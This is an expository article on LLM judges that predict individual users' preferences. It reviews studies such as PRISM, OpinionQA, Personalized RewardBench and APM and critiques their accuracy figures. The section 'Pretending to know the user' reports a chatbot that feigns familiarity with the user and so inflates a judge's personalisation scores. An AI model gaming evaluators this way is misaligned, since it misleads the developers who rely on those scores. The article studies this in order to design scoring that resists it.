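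A mixed panel is more useful against family preference, which differs from judge to judge. If a panel has one judge from each competing family, each judge somewhat favors its own family, and much of the advantage cancels out. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, changing the mix of families on a balanced panel altered 18.5% of outcomes. Balance is harder to arrange on a public leaderboard, where a new developer's system may be scored by a panel with no judge from its own family, while its established competitors each have one.

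## Judging on behalf of a particular person

Researchers can check an ordinary LLM judge against any reader's choice. A personalised judge also receives one user's persona and has to predict which answer that user chose. When two users choose differently from the same pair of answers, a judge that gives the same verdict for both users must be wrong about one of them.

The standard for this task is a first-person judgement, a preference stated by the user concerned. A guess at what the user would like is a third-person judgement, whether it comes from a stranger or a language model. First-person judgements are hard to collect because only one person can supply them, so researchers often simulate them. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) used GPT-4o to simulate participants from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. This produced about 110,000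 preferences, with 50 simulated users for each pair of answers.

*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) checked how often such judges predict what people chose. It used models available in mid-2024, all since replaced, so the percentages it reports don't describe current judges. The problems it found with the task itself are less likely to have gone away.

### Four datasets and four judges

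Each dataset in the study records some facts about a person and something that the person chose or wrote:

- **PRISM** has 1,500 participants from 75 countries, who rated chatbots' answers to their own questions. The judge predicts which of two answers a participant rated higher.
- **OpinionQA** comes from surveys of Americans by Pew Research. The judge predicts which of two options a respondent picked, for 15 questions with 200 respondents each.
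- **Empathetic Conversations** has essays that people wrote in response to news articles. The judge predicts which of two essays a person wrote.
- **Personal Reddit** has posts with their authors' attributes, such as location and income. The judge predicts which of two responses a person wrote.

PRISM is the most relevant of the four to how developers use LLM judges, because it is the only one that involves a preference between two chatbot answers. OpinionQA is about opinions, and the other two are about authorship.

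The PRISM personas list nine facts, including age, sex, education, religion and country of birth. The OpinionQA personas add political party, ideology and income, and those for Empathetic Conversations include scores on five personality traits. PRISM participants also described their values and how they wanted an AI system to behave, but Dong and colleagues did not list these statements among the facts they gave the judge. The statements may well have been more useful to the judge than facts such as marital status.

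Dong and colleagues tested each judge in three settings. In the plain setting, the judge chose between two answers. In the second, it also rated its certainty from 1 to 100. In the third, which they used only for PRISM and Empathetic Conversations, it could call a tie but didn't rate its certainty. The table shows accuracy in the plain setting, where guessing would give 50%. The paper calls one judge "GPT-4", but its appendix lists the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Command R+ is a model from Cohere.

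| Dataset | GPT-4 | Command R+ | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | 94.6% | 96.4% | 94.9% | 79.6% |
| PRISM | 72.8% | 72.0% | 72.2% | 65.6% |
| OpinionQA | 63.5% | 61.6% | 62.9% | 56.9% |
| Empathetic Conversations | 59.1% | 54.1% | 50.7% | 52.9% |
| Average of all four | 72.5% | 71.0% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Average without Personal Reddit | 65.1% | 62.6% | 61.9% | 58.5% |

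GPT-4's average of 72.5% is below the 80% agreement that Zheng and colleagues reported for general judging without ties, and it falls to about 65% without Personal Reddit. That dataset was designed to test whether a model can infer personal attributes from what someone writes, so the text often contains the answer. Dong and colleagues give the example of a persona that mentions outdoor activities, with one response about loving hiking and another about watching films indoors. Matching the persona to the hiking response takes reading comprehension but hardly any insight into taste.

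The PRISM figure also comes from a fairly easy selection of pairs. Participants rated answers on a hidden 100-point scale. Dong and colleagues counted ratings within 10 points of each other as ties and left these out of the plain setting. But they also removed refusals, which people usually rate badly, and this probably made the test somewhat harder.

The results with ties are hard to interpret. About a fifth of the items were ties, and Dong and colleagues report that the judges rarely chose the tie option. A judge that never chose it would get all of those items wrong, so GPT-4's accuracy on PRISM should have fallen from 72.8% to about 58%, but the paper reports 72.7%. GPT-4 must have either recognised many of the ties or been given items that differed in some other way.

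### Facts that don't bear on the question

Dong and colleagues attribute much of the low accuracy to persona sparsity, meaning that the known facts about a person don't bear on the question. In their example, knowing that someone is a doctor gives little indication of which drinks that person likes. A long persona can still be sparse. Ten facts about a person's background may predict their vote quite well but be useless for predicting whether they want a recipe as a list or a paragraph.

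A simple model shows what sparsity does to accuracy. Suppose the persona settles a share s of the questions and the judge can only guess on the rest. Then

accuracy = s + (1 − s)/2

If a persona either settles a question or leaves the judge to guess between two equally likely answers, GPT-4's 63.5% accuracy on OpinionQA would mean that the persona settles 27% of the questions. Even a perfect reader of personas would score no higher on average, because it would have to guess on the other 73%. Real personas give hints of varying strength, but this simplified case shows why a better judge might not help much.

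This is also an upper estimate of how much the persona helps on OpinionQA, because survey answers rarely split evenly. If respondents split 64 to 36 on average, a judge could match GPT-4 by always choosing the more popular option. Dong and colleagues don't report that baseline, but they do report 57.5% accuracy without a persona, so the persona probably added about six points at most.

Empathetic Conversations has a different problem. Its news articles were chosen to provoke empathy, and most people responded to them in similar ways. Many people might have written the same essay, so even a detailed persona can't identify its author.

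A persona can also omit whatever guided the person's choice. *Drift* (2025), a paper on personalising chatbots, points out that PRISM participants' stated profiles may not match the preferences they applied when rating answers. For example, someone who describes herself as religious may have rated answers mostly on clarity.

### Keeping only the confident judgements

If the judge can recognise when a persona is uninformative, developers can discard its verdicts on those items. Dong and colleagues therefore asked the judge to give a certainty from 1 to 100 with each choice. In their prompt, 1 to 20 means that the profile has little or no relevant evidence, and 81 to 100 means that it has "direct and explicit evidence" for the choice. They counted judgements with a certainty of at least 80 as confident.

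| Judge and dataset | Share of items kept | Accuracy, kept | Accuracy, discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, PRISM | 12% | 90.8% | 70.3% |
| Command R+, PRISM | 15% | 89.3% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, PRISM | 76% | 75.3% | 62.5% |
| GPT-3.5, PRISM | 77% | 67.3% | 59.9% |
| GPT-4, OpinionQA | 16% | 80.4% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, OpinionQA | 45% | 70.6% | 56.6% |
| GPT-3.5, OpinionQA | 97% | 56.8% | 57.8% |

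(The counts printed beside GPT-4's two confident figures, 108 of 120 and 385 of 480, give 90.0% and 80.2%.)

GPT-4's confident judgements were about 20 points more accurate than its others on both PRISM and OpinionQA, so its certainty is a useful signal of accuracy. But it was rarely confident. A developer would need over 800 PRISM comparisons or over 600 OpinionQA questions to get 100 confident judgements. On Empathetic Conversations, GPT-4 was confident about only 4 of 506 items. It got all four right, but four items are too few to show how accurate its confident judgements are on that dataset.

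The same threshold also works differently for different judges. Llama 3 was confident about three quarters of the PRISM items, while Command R+ was confident about only two of the 3,015 OpinionQA items. GPT-3.5's confident judgements on OpinionQA were no more accurate than its others. A developer therefore can't assume that a threshold of 80 will suit a new judge, and needs first-person labels to measure the judge's accuracy at each threshold.

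Discarding uncertain items also changes what an evaluation measures. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a personalised chatbot pleases its users more than an ordinary one. The items kept are those where the choice is obvious to the judge, and they may differ from the 84% or 88% that were discarded. If the personalised chatbot does badly on subtle questions of taste, an evaluation of only the obvious ones could easily miss it.

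### Personal taste or general quality

A judge may be confident and correct without using the persona. If one answer is accurate and the other is nonsense, the judge can predict the user's choice without knowing anything about the user. PRISM has many such pairs because its answers came from 21 models of very different sizes and abilities.

Dong and colleagues tested this indirectly by removing facts from the persona. If certainty reflects the evidence in the persona, it should fall as the persona shrinks. In the June 2024 preprint, they cut the persona first to education, location and ethnicity, and then to religion alone, which they considered the least important of these facts. The table shows GPT-4's results.

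| Persona | Confident on OpinionQA | Correct | Confident on PRISM | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All facts | 480 | 80.4% | 120 | 90.8% |
| Education, location, ethnicity | 239 | 83.3% | 115 | 90.4% |
| Religion only | 10 | 40.0% | 92 | 88.0% |

Certainty worked as intended on OpinionQA, where GPT-4 was almost never confident when it had only a person's religion. On PRISM, with the same information, it was still confident on 92 items and judged 81 of them correctly. Its accuracy over all PRISM items, calculated from the printed counts, was 72.7% both with the full persona and with religion alone.

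A user's religion is rarely direct and explicit evidence of which of two chatbot answers they would prefer, so GPT-4 was evidently not applying the certainty scale as written. It probably reported high certainty when one answer was plainly better. Dong and colleagues agree that PRISM answers often differ enough in quality to reveal the preferred one regardless of the persona.

Their test without any persona supports this. Accuracy on PRISM was 68.5%, compared with 72.8% with the full persona, so more than four fifths of the judge's margin over guessing required no information about the user. (The paper labels both figures as Command R+'s, but 72.8% is GPT-4's result in the main table. If only the 68.5% belongs to Command R+, the persona added 3.5 points instead of 4.3.)

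Newer models can also predict PRISM choices without a profile. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (Li, Zhong and Kamalloo, 2026) tested three Qwen 3 models on PRISM conversations about values and controversial subjects, where personal views should matter most. Without a profile, the models reached F1 scores of 0.67 to 0.71. F1 combines the share of predicted preferences that are correct with the share of real preferences that are predicted, so it isn't directly comparable with accuracy.

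The published version of the study, from November 2024, replaces the religion test with separate tests of location, ethnicity and education. Dong and colleagues report that GPT-4, when given any one of these facts, made no confident judgements on PRISM and was right only 59% to 61% of the time. This would suggest that certainty does depend on the persona after all. But the accuracy is well below the 68.5% reported without a persona, and it is hard to see why learning where a user lives should make a judge so much worse. Dong and colleagues don't explain the drop, and the new tests also cover fewer items, between 818 and 860 instead of about 990.

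The religion result is therefore less secure than the preprint suggests. The comparison with no persona is better evidence that PRISM mostly tests general quality, because it doesn't depend on which fact remains in the persona. Developers can run the same comparison on their own data. If a judge does nearly as well without the persona, its accuracy is not evidence that it can represent individual users.

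### Can other people do any better?

Low accuracy might reflect a difficult task more than a weak judge. Dong and colleagues therefore gave 300 OpinionQA items to 30 American crowdworkers, who read the same personas and predicted the respondents' answers. Three workers judged each item, and their majority vote counted as the human prediction.

| Third-person judge | All items | Confident items |
|---|---|---|
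| GPT-4 | 187 of 300 (62.3%) | 38 of 48 (79.2%) |
| Majority of three people | 190 of 300 (63.3%) | 30 of 42 (71.4%) |
| Single people | 536 of 899 (59.6%) | 94 of 146 (64.4%) |

Overall, GPT-4 and the majority of three people did equally well. Dong and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 surpasses people on confident items, but the comparison with the majority can't establish this. The difference is 7.8 points and its standard error is

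√(0.792 × 0.208/48 + 0.714 × 0.286/42) = 9.1 points

The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 points in the human workers' favour to 26 points in GPT-4's. GPT-4 and the workers each chose the items they were confident about, so the two percentages cover different questions, and one set may have been easier.

GPT-4's lead over individual crowdworkers on confident items is nearly 15 points, or about two standard errors if the judgements are independent. The judgements aren't fully independent, because three people judged each item, so this is only weak evidence that GPT-4 judges its own certainty better than a typical crowdworker does.

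People also did badly, which is the more important result. On average, two workers agreed on only 59.7% of items. Dong and colleagues call this reasonably high consistency, but it corresponds to a kappa of only 0.19 if the two options are about equally common. Strangers who read the same ten facts about someone often draw different conclusions, and their conclusions are often wrong.

Agreement with third-person judges is therefore a poor way to validate a personalised judge. In a separate check, Li and colleagues had nine graduate students read users' profiles and pick the more personalised and useful of two answers. An LLM judge agreed with the students' majority on 90% of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.80, which is high even after correcting for chance. But none of the users took part, so the result shows only that the judge and the students interpret profiles in much the same way, and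 both could be wrong about the person a profile describes.

People aren't perfectly consistent about their own preferences, although Dong and colleagues treat first-person judgements as always accurate. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later to talk to four chatbots, then rate and rank them. Participants ranked their highest-rated chatbot first in only 68.8% of trials, even though they made both judgements in the same session.

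Given a participant's profile and the four conversations, GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite in 40.1% of trials, compared with 25% for guessing. It is fairer to measure its shortfall against 68.8% than against 100%. The profiles included participants' own statements about their values and the AI behaviour they wanted, so adding such statements isn't enough to solve the problem. Across all participants, GPT-4o's estimates of each chatbot's popularity still had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ones, because its mistakes about individuals mostly cancelled out.

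### How much a persona can explain

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how much persona variables explain before any language model is involved. These variables include demographics and, in some datasets, attitudes and habits. The researchers took ten datasets in which several people had rated the same texts, for example for toxicity or politeness, and fitted

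rating = effect of persona variables + effect of the text + remainder

The text term gives each text its own average, so a comment that everybody finds offensive doesn't count as evidence about the people who rated it. The marginal R² is the share of all variation in ratings that comes from the persona term. The table gives examples, along with one survey question with no text to vary.

| What people rated or chose | Persona | Text | Neither |
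|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness of emails | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% |
| Social bias in posts | 3.1% | 72.7% | 24.2% |
| Irony in posts | 9.1% | 19.8% | 71.1% |
| Toxicity of posts | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |
| Vote for US president, 2012 | 71.9% | – | 28.1% |

Persona variables explained at most 10.6% of the variation in each of the ten rating datasets. They explained far more of the variation in presidential vote, which is closely tied to party and ideology. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports a similar pattern for labels of sexism in tweets. Differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation, leaving 8% for demographics and unexplained error together.

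A small share of variance can still give a judge a useful advantage. Suppose people fall into two equal groups, and one group prefers answer A with probability 1/2 + δ while the other prefers it with probability 1/2 − δ. Group membership then explains a share R² = 4δ² of the variation in choices, and the best possible judge is right with probability

1/2 + δ = 1/2 + √R²/2

An R² of 1.4% corresponds to an accuracy of 56%, an R² of 10.6% to 66%, and an R² of 71.9% to 92%. If persona variables explain as little of people's preferences between answers as they do of these ratings, a judge that relies on them should be expected to have an accuracy of around 55% to 65%. This is only a rough guide, because Hu and Collier studied ratings of texts, not choices between chatbot answers.

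Language models also use only part of the information in the variables. Hu and Collier had models predict individual ratings with and without a persona in the prompt. For irony, the persona raised GPT-4's kappa with the raters from 0.12 to 0.20. For the two toxicity datasets they tested, it lowered kappa from 0.42 to 0.40 and from 0.24 to 0.20. Personas helped most when raters disagreed often but only slightly, so that the model had to move a prediction from 3 to 4, for example, rather than from 0 to 4.

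They then used 21 questions from the 2012 American National Election Studies survey, each with two sets of persona variables, to see how predictions improve as personas become more informative. One of the best models, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2, captured 81% of the variance that a regression fitted to people's answers could explain. When the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, the models' predictions often explained almost none. Most of the rating datasets are in that range. A developer can first fit a regression on a small human sample to check whether a simulation is worth running.

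The regression is a weak baseline, as Hu and Collier acknowledge, because it adds up the effects of the variables separately. It would miss an effect of being young, for instance, if that effect existed only in one country. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports that rich combinations of attributes explain substantially more of the variation between annotators than single attributes do. Yet *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) finds that adding attributes to a prompt can reduce a model's agreement with people. Both can be true, because a model trained on people's ratings can learn which combinations matter, while a prompted judge has to rely on associations from its earlier training, including stereotypes.

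Examples of a person's earlier choices may be more useful than demographics. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gave judges up to eight of an annotator's past judgements, sometimes with the annotator's spoken reasons. The annotators could prefer either answer or choose neutral. With eight examples and reasons, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 48.2% to 58.1% on harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% on helpfulness.

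He and colleagues also examined separately the 20% to 23% of items on which an annotator disagreed with the majority. A judge that only recognises general quality would do badly on these items, and one that always gave the majority's verdict would get none right. Averaged over all configurations, the judges matched the annotator on 36% to 37% of these items. Guessing at random among the three options would match 33%, though it would do much worse than the judges on the remaining items. Over all items, the judges did not reliably beat a rule that always predicts the annotator's own most common verdict.

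## Why tests of personalised judging give different answers

Studies from 2025 and 2026 put the accuracy of personalised judges between about 40% and over 97%, although the lowest figures come from tests with three or four options instead of two. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.5% agreement with people, while *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) reports 61.6% for a judge that predicted which descriptions home buyers would prefer. The judges themselves probably explain little of the gap, since one was Qwen2.5-32B and the other GPT-4o mini, both from 2024. The studies differ more in what the researchers gave the judge and whose opinion they counted as correct.

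| Study | What the judge receives | Whose judgement is the standard | Result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Rubric of the user's wishes | Annotators using the same rubric | 97.5% | 50% |
| Li and colleagues | Profile | Majority of students reading the same profile | 90.1% | 50% |
| Yang | Stated preferences, past choices and reasons | The buyer | 61.6% | 50% |
| He and colleagues, harmlessness | Eight past judgements with reasons | The annotator concerned | 58.1% | 33% |
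| Kirk and colleagues | Profile | The participant | 40.1% | 25% |

People with the same information as the judge set the standard in the top two rows, and the users themselves set it in the other three.

### Checking answers against a rubric

Personalized RewardBench takes its questions from LaMP-QA, a dataset in which each question comes with the asker's detailed account of what they needed. Language models extracted the main points from each account, and annotators checked them (*P-GenRM*, 2026). These points, about five per question, are the user's rubric.

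For each of 2,830 questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer meant to follow the rubric and one meant to avoid it. Five annotators divided the pairs among themselves and used the rubric to score every answer from 1 to 5. Answers written to follow the rubric averaged 4.8 to 4.9, and the others averaged about 1.5. Qwen2.5-32B then scored the same answers with the same rubric.

The annotators gave the rubric-following answer the higher score in 2,827 of the 2,830 pairs, and the judge did so in 2,759. The 97.5% therefore mostly measures how often the judge recognises which answer was written to follow instructions it can read. Most of the disagreements were ties, and the judge preferred the opposite answer in only nine pairs. The users' accounts link the rubrics to real people, but none of those people said which answer they preferred.

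Ma and colleagues also tested judges on these pairs without the rubric. Gemini 3 Flash did best, scoring 72% to 76% depending on the subject, while GPT-5.1 scored 65% to 71%. With the rubric, which told it what the user wanted, Gemini scored 98% to 99%, a gain of 23 to 25 points.

Gemini saw only the question and the two answers, so even its 72% to 76% accuracy doesn't show that it could predict anything personal. Ma and colleagues attribute this accuracy to personal wishes overlapping with ordinary good advice. One user's rubric, for example, included communication with a supervisor, which would be sensible advice for almost anyone with that problem. The annotators also rated the rubric-avoiding answers lower for helpfulness, at 4.3 to 4.6 compared with 4.9 to 5.0, so Gemini could pick the right answer in some pairs from general quality alone.

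### Choosing for somebody described in a profile

The 90.1% figure comes from the check against nine graduate students. Li and colleagues had a language model write the profiles from people's posts on Bluesky, a social network, but took the questions from URS Bench, a separate collection of user queries. The people behind the profiles had therefore never asked the questions, so there was no user's own choice to use as the standard.

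*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports similarly high agreement between human annotators and a judge that checks whether a chatbot has used a stored preference sensibly. The judge, GPT-4.1, compared each response with a statement of the user's real intent and scored the errors from 0 to 5. The weighted kappa was 0.87, but the annotators followed the same guidelines as the judge, so it too measures agreement about how to apply a given standard.

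High agreement with outside readers is compatible with poor prediction of the user. In the survey test by Dong and colleagues, a majority of three strangers predicted a respondent's answer 63.3% of the time. Suppose a judge agrees with such a majority on 90% of questions, and its disagreements are unrelated to whether the majority is right. Its accuracy on the respondents' own answers would be

0.90 × 0.633 + 0.10 × 0.367 = 60.6%

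The judge would reach 73.3% if every disagreement corrected a mistake by the majority, and fall to 53.3% if every disagreement introduced one. The same judge could therefore score 90% in one kind of study and 61% in the other. This example isn't an estimate for URS Bench, because its two percentages come from different tasks, but it shows that a score of 90% in the first kind of study is compatible with a wide range of scores in the second.

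Li and colleagues got weaker results when they tested models on real choices by PRISM participants. They fine-tuned three Qwen 3 models on preferences that another model had predicted from the Bluesky profiles. The fine-tuned models had F1 scores of 0.68 to 0.72, about the same as after training on invented profiles. Replacing the real profiles with the invented ones had left 87.2% of the training labels unchanged, so most of the labels probably depended little on the person described. The researchers attributed this to information lost when they converted the profiles to PRISM's fixed categories.

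A more direct approach is to ask both the user and outsiders about the same conversation. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) does this for conversational style. Participants rated how close a chatbot's style was to their own in 314 dialogues, and outsiders rated 96 dialogues while imagining they were the user. Researchers can then measure how far an outsider's impression differs from the user's instead of assuming they match.

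### Predicting the choices of real people

Yang's 61.6% has the right standard, because the people who supplied the choices were the ones being predicted. About 100 people familiar with Chicago's housing market rated which features of a home mattered to them. Each then compared ten pairs of property descriptions without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. GPT-4o mini received a buyer's first few choices, with the buyer's reasons, and predicted the rest. It did better than chance for 79.2% of the buyers.

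Some of that success may be unrelated to individual taste. Buyers preferred descriptions from Yang's system, AI Realtor, to those by professional estate agents 70% of the time. On those pairs, a rule that always chose AI Realtor would be right 70% of the time without using any information about the buyer. Preferences were presumably more evenly split on other pairs, so the 70% and the 61.6% aren't directly comparable, but 61.6% still isn't clear evidence of personalisation.

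Yang also examined the judge's mistakes by hand and found no pattern he could explain in more than half of them (56.1%). Among the rest, the judge sometimes favoured the longer description, and some buyers had picked a winner but commented that the descriptions made no difference to them. In other cases, the buyer's choice reflected a preference they had never listed, or contradicted one they had listed.

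He and colleagues found that some people are consistently harder to simulate than others. Their judges did worse on annotators who often disagreed with the consensus, and on those who often chose "neutral", most clearly when rating helpfulness. How often someone chose neutral was fairly stable between the two tasks, with a correlation of 0.73, though only ten annotators did both.

The judges in these tests with real people date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so current models may well do better, though persona sparsity limits them too. Kirk and colleagues also found problems with GPT-4o that accuracy figures don't capture. When it played the participants in full conversations, it chose different topics than the real people did, varied much less from one "person" to the next, and had a stronger position bias.

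### The case for stating wishes first

A judge with a rubric doesn't have to infer what the user wants, which is the hardest part of the task. It only has to check an answer against a list, and judges do this well, as they do when grading against a reference answer. Ma and colleagues tested the same model on the same pairs with and without a rubric, so the rise from at most 76% to at least 98% is good evidence that stating the user's wishes makes judging much easier.

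Judging against a rubric is also practical, because a chatbot can ask its users how they want it to answer, and they can correct a rubric that is wrong. Participants in the study by Kirk and colleagues were more favourable towards personalisation based on preferences they had stated than towards methods that infer preferences from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles. A rubric judge is probably the right tool for a developer who wants to know whether a chatbot followed a user's stated instructions, and the developer may not need to know the user's overall preference.

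People can't always say in advance what they'll care about. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), participants compared app designs. Some liked images because they made information easier to take in, while others rejected them as distracting. The features people mentioned also depended on the designs in front of them. For instance, they were more likely to mention font readability when the app was for reading. A rubric written beforehand would miss such preferences, so a judge could apply it perfectly and still choose the design the user likes less.

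The pairs in Personalized RewardBench are also unusually easy to judge once the rubric is known, because one answer follows it almost completely and the other hardly at all. A developer comparing two versions of a personalised chatbot will see many pairs in which both answers satisfy most of the rubric. The judge then has to decide which of the user's wishes matters more, and the 97.5% score is little evidence of how well it would do that.

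High accuracy on these pairs also doesn't reliably predict how useful a reward model will be for training. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to select answers or train a model, then had the rubric judge grade the resulting answers. The reward models' ranking by benchmark accuracy had a correlation of only 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 with their ranking in PPO. These correlations were higher than those for two earlier benchmarks, but with six models neither is distinguishable from zero. The least accurate model ranked second in both tests.

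### Pretending to know the user

A judge without a precise rubric may reward an answer for sounding personal. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested this in *APM* with 100 ordinary prompts. Qwen3.5-27B, which had no information about any user, answered them once with no special instructions, once with an instruction to write as if it knew the user well, and once with an instruction to be warm. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the answers for personalisation from 1 to 10, first with no user information and then with a randomly chosen list of traits or a persona.

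| Instruction to the chatbot | General quality | Personalisation, no user information | Personalisation, list of traits | Personalisation, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 |
| Pretend to know the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 |
| Be warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 |

Pretending to know the user raised the personalisation score by 369% when the judge had no user information, even though the judge thought the answers were worse overall. This is the most extreme case, because the judge had nothing to check the pretence against. With a list of traits, the increase was only 12.5%, and the instruction to be warm did slightly better. With a persona, the score more than doubled but stayed very low. (A score of 0.81 is below the bottom of the stated scale, which the paper doesn't explain.)

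Real readers may be less impressed by personalisation for its own sake. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three annotators compared generic answers with answers that used facts about the user, which a majority of the annotators had already judged relevant. They found the personalised answers only marginally better overall, and worse for some open models. An example from Li and colleagues shows how personalisation can make an answer worse. After training on profiles, one of their models answered a question about hazardous incidents by bringing in the user's interest in *Barbie* and the anime *Tamako Market*.

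### Making it worthless to ignore the user

Spohn and colleagues fix the scoring by replacing the broad question of how personalised an answer is with ten narrow ones, such as how elaborate, casual or persuasive it is. They then reward following each of these principles as often as they reward doing the opposite. If the judge gives an answer a score of s for a principle, a user who likes that principle contributes s points and a user who dislikes it contributes 11 − s. The average is

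(s + 11 − s) / 2 = 5.5

whatever s is. Suppose one user likes elaborate answers and another likes brief ones. The judge gives a long answer 9 for elaborateness and a short answer 3.

| What the chatbot does | User who likes elaborate answers | User who likes brief answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes the long answer | 9 | 11 − 9 = 2 | 5.5 |
| Always writes the short answer | 3 | 11 − 3 = 8 | 5.5 |
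| Gives each user the preferred answer | 9 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Gets the two users the wrong way round | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

A chatbot can average above 5.5 only by changing its answers between the two users in the direction each prefers. This holds even if the judge is biased. If the judge rated every answer one point too elaborate, a chatbot that always wrote the long answer would still average 5.5, with 10 from one user and 1 from the other. When Spohn and colleagues scored the answers from their experiment this way, reversing each score with a 50% chance, the pretending chatbot got 5.42 and the ordinary one 5.52.

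The full APM benchmark applies the same idea to simulated users. Each user has a way of writing, such as enthusiastic or anxious, and a hidden random table links it to preferred answer styles. An enthusiastic user might want persuasive answers in one run and the opposite in the next. The chatbot's reward is

reward = sum over principles of (user's preference × judge's score)

A preference is positive if the user likes the principle and negative if they dislike it. Because the preferences average zero and don't depend on the answer, any chatbot that ignores the user has an expected reward of zero. The random table also prevents a chatbot from earning reward through stereotypes, such as assuming that enthusiastic people like enthusiastic answers.

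A drawback of APM is that it removes real patterns along with stereotypes. If anxious people do tend to want gentle answers, a chatbot that uses this pattern gets no credit for it. The users are also simulated, and their preferences are correct by definition. APM can therefore show that a system adapts to different users, which the earlier personalisation scores couldn't, but it can't show that the system would please any real users.

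### Which model wins for which user

Evidence that a judge responds to the user's description has the same limit. *From Feelings to Metrics* compared models on 200 short programming problems for four personas. Each problem appeared in its original form, rewritten to suit the persona, and reworded without personal content. LLM judges chose the better answer from the persona's point of view. The table shows how often they preferred GPT-5.1 to the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B.

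| Version of the problem | Beginner | Intermediate | Researcher | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| Reworded, not personal | 6% | 2% | 10% | 93% |
| Personalised | 77% | 55% | 43% | 58% |

For beginner and intermediate users, personalising the problem changed which model won, while rewording it without personal content had little effect. A developer who tested only the original problems would choose the smaller model for both groups, even if those users' real requests looked more like the personalised versions.

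In the first row, the models answered the same problems for every persona, yet GPT-5.1's win rate went from 3% for beginners to 91% for advanced users. The description of the user therefore determined most of the verdicts. This makes it important to know whether real beginners would agree with the verdicts, which a judge that simulates them can't show.

### Whether more history helps

More information about a user can improve predictions, depending on how the system uses it. The best method that Spohn and colleagues tested trains a small classifier to identify a simulated user's main preference, then tells the chatbot to follow it. With one past conversation per user, this method beat the unpersonalised chatbot for about 60% of users, excluding ties. With four conversations, the figure rose to 69%, compared with 74% when the chatbot was told the true preference.

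A method that showed the chatbot examples of what similar users liked and disliked hardly improved with more conversations, whereas summaries of those users' preferences worked better as the history grew. Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern with real histories, where adding up to ten of a user's past questions and accounts directly to the prompt made off-the-shelf reward models less accurate. When they trained another model to turn the history into a likely rubric, accuracy recovered and often exceeded what the reward models had achieved without history.

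Results also depend on the kind of history the judge is given. In a study by He and colleagues, the judge received annotators' past choices along with records of what they clicked on, how long they looked at it and in what order. These records often lowered accuracy, while the annotators' spoken reasons helped most. Reasons take more effort to collect, but they give the judge criteria it would otherwise have to infer from a few choices.

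Even training on a person's real ratings doesn't guarantee large gains. Kirk and colleagues trained one chatbot on everyone's PRISM ratings and another that also learned from each participant's own ratings. When the participants came back two years later, they liked the individually trained chatbot only marginally better. Their tastes may have changed, or they may have mostly liked the same things.

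Some of what a user wants isn't recorded in their history. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models as phone assistants for a simulated user with 3,051 recorded activities. The history might show the user's usual restaurant, for example, but not how many people were coming to dinner the next day. Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven, satisfied 76.3% of the requirements it could infer from the history and 51.3% of those only the user could supply.

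The assistants could ask questions, but Opus 5 asked for only 44% of the details it needed from the user. Adding a step for clarifying questions could raise the success rate substantially, but it also led the assistants to ask more unnecessary questions.

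## Using human labels to check and correct a judge

GPT-4 agreed with people on 66% of MT-Bench comparisons, but a developer still has to decide whether that is high enough to use it as a judge. A small sample of human labels can help with that decision, and can also help correct the win rate calculated from the judge's verdicts.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the judge with the people it would replace. Their test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

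1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, work out what share of the remaining annotators the judge agrees with, and what share the left-out person agrees with.
3. Count how often the judge does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge. A tie counts for both.
4. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's result, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.
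5. Use a t-test to check whether the judge's result is higher than the person's reduced one by more than chance would explain.
6. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct for running several related tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Suppose three people vote A, A and B, and the judge picks A. If the B voter is left out, the judge agrees with both remaining people and the B voter agrees with neither, so the judge wins the item. If one of the A voters is left out, the judge and that voter each agree with one of the two remaining people, so the item is a tie.

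The allowance can decide the result. Suppose that over 100 items the judge is closer to the other people on 15, the left-out person is closer on 20, and they tie on 65. The judge is worse by 5 percentage points. With an allowance of 0.2, the test still counts the judge as beating this person (t = −2.5), but with 0.1 the result is not significant (t = −0.8). Passing therefore means the judge isn't much worse than a person, given what it saves.

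None of the six models that Calderon and colleagues tested passed the test on MT-Bench with any prompt, although nearly all passed when labelling the sentiment of restaurant reviews. GPT-4o failed even though it matched the annotators' majority label on MT-Bench 68% of the time, close to GPT-4's 66% agreement with people in the study by Zheng and colleagues. The MT-Bench sample had only about two annotators per item, so the remaining annotators were usually one person. That makes it hard for any judge to pass, so GPT-4o's failure is weak evidence that it was worse than the annotators.

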